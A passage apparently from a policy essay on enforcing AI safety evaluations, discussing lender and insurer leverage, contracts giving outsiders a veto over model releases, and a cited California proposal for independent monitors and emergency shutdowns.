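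| Evaluator to lender | Notice within two days, and no new borrowing while an objection stands | Protection for evaluators who give notice |
| Evaluator to customer | A certificate that names the model version and lapses after a major change | The same rule for all government purchases |

Weil expects insurers to make continued cover depend on fixing safety problems. This would be a strong link if developers needed the cover, but they currently don't. The link through lenders is weaker, because a bank can waive its loan terms and might well do so if delaying a release threatened repayment.

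Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers first publish who can stop a release, then sign contracts that give an outsider that power, and finally come under a law that makes the arrangement permanent. One company can take the first step alone. The second is harder, because a developer that gives an outsider a veto may lose business to one that doesn't.

A law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer to hold a release while a serious finding remained unresolved. It would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers obeying a statute are not conspiring. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in November 2026 California proposed independent monitors inside AI companies and emergency shutdowns. Such a state law could bind developers that do business in California, but it would be much harder to stop a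 foreign competitor from publishing its weights elsewhere.
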